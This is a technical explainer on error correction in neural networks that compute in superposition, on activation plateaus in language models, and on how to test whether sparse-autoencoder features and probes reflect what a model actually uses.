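A deep network passes interference from each layer to the next. Engineers protect messages from noise by choosing codewords that a decoder can repair. In theory, a deep network that computes in superposition also needs some kind of error correction, and researchers have looked for signs of it in language models since 2024.

### How a code repairs a damaged word

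The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The code below encodes two bits as five, and any two of its codewords are at least a distance of 3 apart. The last two columns give each codeword's distance from two words that a receiver might get.

| Message | Codeword | Distance from 01111 | Distance from 11111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00000 | 4 | 5 |
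| 01 | 01011 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10101 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 11110 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the sender transmits 01011 and the channel flips the third bit. The receiver gets 01111, and the decoder restores the nearest codeword, 01011. If the channel flips the first bit as well, the receiver gets 11111. The nearest codeword is then 11110, so the decoder returns the wrong message.

Let D be the smallest distance between any two codewords. After t errors, the received word is t away from the correct codeword and at least D − t away from every other. The correct codeword is therefore the nearest if t is less than D − t, so the code can correct up to (D − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, which is called its correction radius. A code with a D of 3 or 4 corrects one error, and a code with a D of 5 corrects two.

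Redundancy makes error correction possible. The code uses only four of the 32 five-bit words, which leaves space around each codeword. If all 32 were codewords, the minimum distance D would be 1, and every error would turn one codeword into another.

### Rounding with two ReLUs

The errors in a network layer are small shifts in feature values, not flipped bits. One layer can often tolerate them, but they can grow if later layers pass them on. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 0.5 after six layers, and a threshold halfway between off and on would no longer work. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, warn that errors could grow exponentially when their universal AND layers are stacked, so they put a correction layer between each pair.

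The simplest way to correct an on/off feature is to round it. Two ReLUs can do this:

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

| Value | After one rounding | After two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

The function removes errors of up to 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.75 its slope is 2, so it doubles the difference between nearby values. If a feature is off but has a value of 0.40, rounding moves it back towards 0, but if the value is 0.60, rounding moves it further from the truth, just as a decoder returns the wrong codeword after too many errors.

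Rounding works only if there is a gap between the values for "off" and "on", which plays the same role as the distance between codewords. Hänni and colleagues prove that without this gap, two features can each be linearly separable even though no single layer can make their AND linearly separable. A feature with continuous values, such as the strength of a sentiment, has no such gap. A network could still set the feature's smallest values to zero, but it could not distinguish an error of 0.1 from a real change of 0.1.

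### A correction layer that shares neurons

Rounding every feature separately would take two ReLUs per feature, so the layer would need more neurons than features. Hänni and colleagues avoid this by re-encoding the features and then rounding the neurons.

Their layer gives each feature a new random codeword of about √(d/k) neurons, with a weight of +1 or −1 to each. It reads out every feature linearly and adds each result to the neurons in that feature's new codeword. These two steps combine into a single d × d matrix. Without errors, every neuron would then hold a whole number, because the features are on or off and the weights are ±1. The layer rounds each value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2 with a staircase of eight ReLUs, which removes any error below 1/3.

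For example, with d = 10,000 neurons, m = 20,000 features and k = 4 active features, each codeword has about 50 neurons and each neuron belongs to about 100 codewords. If the old directions are random, a typical readout error is √(4/10,000), or 0.02. A neuron adds up 100 of these errors with random signs, so its total error is typically 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. This is below 1/3, but close enough that about one neuron in ten would round to the wrong number.

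The same calculation shows how many features such a layer can handle. The typical error on a neuron grows like √m, and for fixed k it stays below a constant only if m is at most of order d^1.5. This bound gives the width of order m^(2/3) for deep circuits. But the constants are large. I estimate that with four active features, a layer needs more than 100,000 neurons to hold as many features as neurons and still round every neuron correctly.

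The layer removes the error accumulated from earlier layers, but not all interference. The new codewords overlap, so reading a feature from the corrected activations still gives an error of order √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors.

### Flat regions around real activations

If later layers correct small errors, a small change to an activation vector should have almost no effect downstream, but the effect should rise sharply once the change is large enough. To test this, researchers record an activation vector at an early layer, shift it in a chosen direction, run the rest of the network and measure how much the late activations or the output change.

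Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this test on GPT-2 small. They rotated activation vectors from ordinary text towards random directions, keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They called these regions of little change activation plateaus. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately.

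In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that these regions emerge during training and that their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

Plateaus in random directions are only weak evidence of correction in superposition, because a random push hardly affects any single feature. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a random push of length 1 changes a typical feature's readout by about 0.04. Among 20,000 features, the largest change would be only about 0.15. If each feature had its own threshold, the network could therefore absorb a random push about six times as long as one along a single feature's direction. A reader of the report likewise objected that the results would follow from linear features and correct behaviour, without any superposition. The reply was that some kind of error correction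 was still necessary, though it need not involve superposition.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that an activation pushed towards another real activation vector left the plateau sooner than one pushed in a random direction. In a later note, Heimersheim was less confident in this result, because a better choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activation vectors made by summing SAE features lack the plateaus found around real activations. If the network corrected errors around every plausible combination of features, these vectors should have plateaus too. Either the SAE's features differ from the ones the network uses, or real activations contain something the sums leave out.

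### Single features compared with mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) test a more specific prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. A network that corrects interference should be insensitive to small changes spread over many features but respond to a large change in one. Leaving the plateau should therefore take a larger perturbation along a mixture of two feature directions than along either direction alone.

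They rotated activation vectors at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, they found the smallest rotation that moved the late activations by a set amount, first along each direction and then along various mixtures. Suppose pushes of size a₁ and a₂ are just enough on their own, and a mixture leaves the plateau when its two components are x and y. They fitted the exponent p in

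(x/a₁)^p + (y/a₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is above 2, a push that mixes directions has to be longer. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be longer than a push along either one by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which rises from 1 at p = 2 towards 1.41 as p grows.

The study compared three kinds of candidate feature direction with three controls. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions belong to the most active features of a published SAE. MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the directions in which activations vary most (PCA), and random differences, which are built like contrastive directions but from unrelated texts.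 The last column of the table gives the extra length an even mixture needs, calculated from each mean exponent.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
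| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent for the contrastive directions. It also appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across all models and variations of the method, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence from MELBO is weaker, since its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three controls.

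Whether p is 2 or larger matters because of superposition. With p = 2, the response is a quadratic function of the push, and a quadratic function can single out at most d directions. A network that gives special treatment to more features than it has dimensions therefore needs a non-quadratic response.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features, all of them known. Its design resembles the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, with random codewords of +1, −1 and 0 and an activation function that is nearly flat around zero. The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in the language models. The low exponents in language models could therefore reflect either weak correction or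 strong correction measured along inaccurate directions.

The exponent is also a poor tool for discovering features. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Other explanations for the plateaus

Normalisation layers could plausibly cause the plateaus. They rescale the activation vector to a standard length before the next component uses it, and a perturbation of fixed size changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, tested this explanation on a version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation layers. As they moved an activation vector gradually from one text's value to another's, the plateaus looked almost the same as in the ordinary model. Plateaus therefore don't require normalisation layers, though normalisation may still have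 shaped what this version learned, because it started as an ordinary GPT-2 and then received further training.

In the same experiments, the plateaus depended on the transformer's feedforward blocks, which apply a nonlinearity to each token's vector separately. Holding these blocks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, whereas doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the push and the measurement. Repeated rounding would produce this pattern, but so would other nonlinear steps that separate two kinds of input.

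A second possibility is that networks are insensitive to activation changes that real text never produces. Real activation vectors may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer, and later layers may not respond to movement away from it, or may undo it. This would explain why random pushes have little effect, but it less clearly explains why mixtures of two concepts have less effect than single concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim nevertheless acknowledge that their results are broadly consistent with this explanation.

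I suggest a third explanation, which applies only to the exponents. If the response is purely quadratic but the effects of two directions on later layers partly cancel, a mixture has less effect than either direction alone, and the fitted exponent exceeds 2. With a cosine similarity of −0.11 between the two effects, an even mixture already needs a 6% longer push. Over hundreds of pairs, this could explain the result only if cancellation were more common than reinforcement. Repeating the test with one direction in each pair reversed would show whether this explanation is right, because cancellation would become reinforcement and the exponent would fall below 2.

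### No guaranteed correction radius

A code with D = 5 corrects every pattern of two errors. A 40° plateau along random directions does not guarantee that a network corrects every error of that size, because the plateau may be much shorter in another direction. In one of the small networks with known features, random pushes had to reach a length of 5.9 to leave the plateau, but pushes along single features needed only about 4.2. Searching for the most sensitive direction therefore gives a better estimate of a network's correction radius than averaging over random directions. The search gives only an upper bound on the radius, because it may miss a shorter push that also leaves the plateau.

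The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues has the same weakness. Its proof assumes that readout errors reach each neuron with random signs, so that they mostly cancel. In the example with 100 codewords per neuron and readout errors of 0.02, the errors added up to about 0.2. An attacker who knows the weights could choose a disturbance whose errors all have the same sign at one neuron, and they would then add up to 2. One wrong neuron out of the 50 in a codeword does little harm, but the attacker can target several at once.

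Superposition can also amplify tiny changes to the input. Suppose 100,000 features are stored along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and an attacker can change every feature's value by 0.0002. If the signs of the changes are random, the readout of a given feature shifts by only about 0.002. If the attacker matches each sign to the sign of the overlap with that feature, the readout shifts by about 0.5, enough to cross a threshold halfway between off and on. Without superposition, the same changes would shift it by just 0.0002. Rounding the features before they are combined would remove the attack, but rounding the neurons afterwards would not.

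Shi and colleagues list superposition among the proposed explanations for adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that their toy networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training them for robustness changed the amount of superposition. Training for robustness had a similar effect in an image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that attacks exploit interference between features, so the arrangement of the feature directions predicts which attacks succeed. Their evidence also comes from synthetic tasks and an image model, so it is unclear how much interference contributes to successful attacks on large language models.

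## Checking that the network uses what was decoded

In communications, the task is finished once the receiver has the right message, but a researcher who correctly decodes "is in French" from a layer still doesn't know whether the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, and the table shows where common tests fall on that scale.

| Level | Claim | Common test |
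| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Representation | Some decoder detects French better than a guess that ignores the activations | Any probe that beats guessing |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder detects French to a stated accuracy | Linear probe, or a classifier that uses a few SAE features |
| 3. Identification | The direction found for French is the right one | Comparison with known directions in synthetic data |
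| 4. Substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Rise in prediction error after the replacement |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing, adding or exchanging the feature |
| 6. Explanation | The account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it | Predicting new edits in advance |

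A claim at one level doesn't imply the claims at lower levels. For example, a dictionary with wrong directions can rebuild activations well enough to preserve the network's behaviour. That result supports a claim at level 4 but not one at level 3.

### Features that a random layer already contains

Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable. Suppose the inputs are on or off, only a few are on at once, the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and there are no biases. To read "A and B", average the neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign, then subtract the average of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other input is on, the averages are:

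| Inputs on | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only A is on, B's weight has no effect, so the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign have the same average as those whose weights have opposite signs. If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the two averages differ. Multiplying this difference by about 2.1 gives the AND of A and B, with a typical error of about 0.1 for 1,000 neurons.

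Nobody trained this layer, and no later layer uses its ANDs. A probe that finds "in French and about law" in a language model may therefore be detecting a by-product that the model doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Samuel Marks found that probes could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. The XOR of A and B is on when exactly one of them is on, and it equals A + B − 2(A and B). If A, B and their AND are all linearly readable, the XOR is too, whether or not the network uses it.

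One control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues that used this control on transformers trained on chess games. SAE features scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board when taken from the trained model and only 0.01 when taken from a random one, so the model learned to represent the board. But probes for castling rights scored 0.89 on the random model, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

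A fully random copy of the network is too weak a control for ANDs, since it may not represent "French" or "law" at all. A stricter control would keep the earlier layers as trained and randomise only the layer under study. If the AND is just as readable afterwards, training that layer did not create it.

### SAEs with random directions

SAEs trained on random models have already served as a control for uneven leverage. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE, using three baselines. The frozen decoder baseline fixes the dictionary directions at random values. The soft-frozen decoder baseline lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder baseline fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so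 training can change only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a version of the TopK SAE with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at once. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use either the single best feature for a concept or the best five, where guessing scores 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
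| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In a fifth test, one language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one.

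The abstract's comparisons (0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing) come from two different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both. Across all the models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

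The baselines are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. The trained direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in this layer. In the frozen-decoder baseline, training still shapes the encoder, and the probing test uses only the encoder's output. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which shrinks the free component to 0.31, single-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether an SAE has found the right directions.

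The editing test also has trouble distinguishing a trained SAE from an edit that does nothing. It exchanges feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and averages two scores, one for whether the country changes and one for whether other facts, such as the language spoken, stay the same. Doing nothing fails the first part and passes the second, for an average of 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

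Convincing descriptions are just as easy to find for random directions as for a model's own coordinates. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. People found a theme for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of random sets of sentences.

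Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing two features could reproduce the effect of copying an activation from a different prompt. They used a task where earlier research had established which properties matter. A frozen random dictionary did much worse than trained ones.

A benchmark also needs a positive control, a dictionary known to be correct. In an audit by Chanin on synthetic data, an SAE with the true directions and exact feature values ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one common score, so no result on that score can support a claim at level 3.

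### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features match the concepts a network uses, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and work better with bad data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. It compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

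For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, first with only the standard methods available and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. When the training data contained wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

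The last test changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the eight tasks, partly because they used irrelevant features. One probe for mentions of a living room used a feature for living rooms but also one for laboratory materials. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight features improved its performance on the changed texts.

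Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that such losses are not evidence against the sparse-code model, because an SAE can have a bad dictionary and a bad encoder even when the activations follow that model exactly. Their synthetic experiments support this, since decoding with the true directions worked where SAEs and linear probes failed.

But their synthetic data was built to follow the sparse-code model, so this success can't show that a language model's activations follow it. On Gemma-2-2B, their method barely beat plain probes, and the test used only familiar kinds of text. The reply would be much stronger if the method also beat logistic regression on the eight tasks with changed texts.

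The two positions are compatible, since Kantamneni and colleagues evaluate current SAEs as tools, while the reply addresses why they fall short. For now, a plain probe is the better choice for anyone with labelled examples of a property. An SAE can also suggest properties that nobody thought to label, a use that these comparisons mostly don't measure. Kantamneni and colleagues found SAE features useful for spotting spurious cues and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

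### Changing a feature and predicting the effect

Only an intervention can show that the network uses a feature. The interpreter predicts what should happen, changes the feature, and measures the result. Removing the French feature on texts where it is active tests whether the network needs it. Adding it on other texts tests whether it is enough to produce the effect. It's best to run both tests, because adding a large amount of the feature may also trigger behaviour that it never causes on ordinary text.

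Readable features can have very little effect on a model's performance. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text in several language models, according to Shi and colleagues. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

The standard control is a random change of the same size. "Size" should mean the distance the activation vector moves, because switching off an equal number of random features may change nothing if those features are inactive. Random directions are also a weak control, because the activation plateaus described in the previous section mean that even fairly large random pushes have little effect. A better control is an equally large push along a real but unrelated feature. Dawlah and colleagues used this kind of control in their binding experiments.

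Shi and colleagues describe an experiment, reported in 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts. The first part combined a few directions along which small pushes change how likely the model is to produce particular words, and it made up only 6 to 7% of the concept's variance. Exchanging this part for that of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainder, a much larger change that served as the control, did so in 5%. An SAE that reconstructed only the remainder would explain over 90% of the variance but miss most of the effect on the model's answers.

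Interventions can also test whether an interpreter has understood what the features mean. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from Pythia-70M's activations, on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24.4%. The person already knew that gender was the misleading cue, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a cue nobody knew about.

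A feature's description alone is a poor guide to its effect. In a preliminary test from May 2026, a language model ranked the features within groups of three to five, all with similar descriptions, by how likely each was to steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. When it also saw which later features each one influences and which words each one promotes, its score improved to 0.355. Most published descriptions contain only information about the activating texts, so they support a claim at level 1 or 2, far below level 6.

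### What SAE reconstructions leave out

Even the largest SAEs fail to reconstruct part of each activation vector. Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, as Shi and colleagues report, by

0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features in the SAE. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The constant suggests that 18.6% would remain however large the SAE became, but that is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured. The floor on average interference doesn't explain the constant, because it concerns linear readouts of feature values and not the reconstruction of activations.

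The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has structure. A linear function of the activation vector predicts the squared length of this error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, and large SAEs have high error on the same texts as small ones. The error also affects behaviour, since the model's performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues deleted the residual-stream reconstruction errors from their circuits. Published circuits usually keep these errors as extra, unexplained components. In one study of an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output passed through them.

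Some of the error may come from rare features, which are consistent with the sparse-code model and could be included in a larger dictionary trained on more data. Some may also come from a dense component, made of many small values present on every input, which violates the assumption that k is small. A few permanently active directions could absorb this component if it lay in a small subspace, but Engels and colleagues propose a dense component that does not lie in one. Larger sparse dictionaries would then help very little. An SAE's error on Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, hardly falls as the dictionary grows.

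### Circles and curves

The linear model gives each feature one direction and one number. Days of the week may need two numbers, because Engels and colleagues found them arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the activations in the circle's plane from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. A decoder can therefore recover a circle from a model that can barely do the calculation. The circle may also come from correlated one-dimensional features, as discussed earlier.

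A standard SAE can reconstruct the circle perfectly without finding a feature for any day. Three directions at 120° are enough, because any point in the plane is a nonnegative combination of two of them. Each feature would stand for a broad arc covering several days. A richer code can handle this case by making each dictionary entry a group of directions that switch on together. For a circle, the group has two directions, and k is the number of active groups. Compressed sensing already has decoders that select whole groups.

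Finding out which SAE features belong together is the harder problem. Bhalla and colleagues identified the groups for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B by measuring which features were active together. They could not identify these groups by how similar the features' directions were.

Curves that don't lie in a plane break a different assumption, that a larger value means more of the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model that keeps count of characters. As the count increases, the activation moves along a curve through several dimensions, and SAE features divide the curve into short pieces. A large enough dictionary can approximate such a curve closely. For a circle, 12 evenly spaced directions with one active at a time leave about 2% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. But the interpreter then gets dozens of features in place of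 one quantity. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested on calendar years learned some features for the decade and others for the final digit.

A code could instead use whole curves as dictionary entries, where the feature's value sets the position along the curve. The recovery guarantees from compressed sensing would no longer apply directly. A sufficiently flexible curve can also pass close to almost any set of activations, so good reconstruction would be even weaker evidence than it is for an SAE. If the curve represents a character count, a much better test is to move an activation along it by the distance that corresponds to ten characters and check whether the model behaves as if the count had changed by ten.
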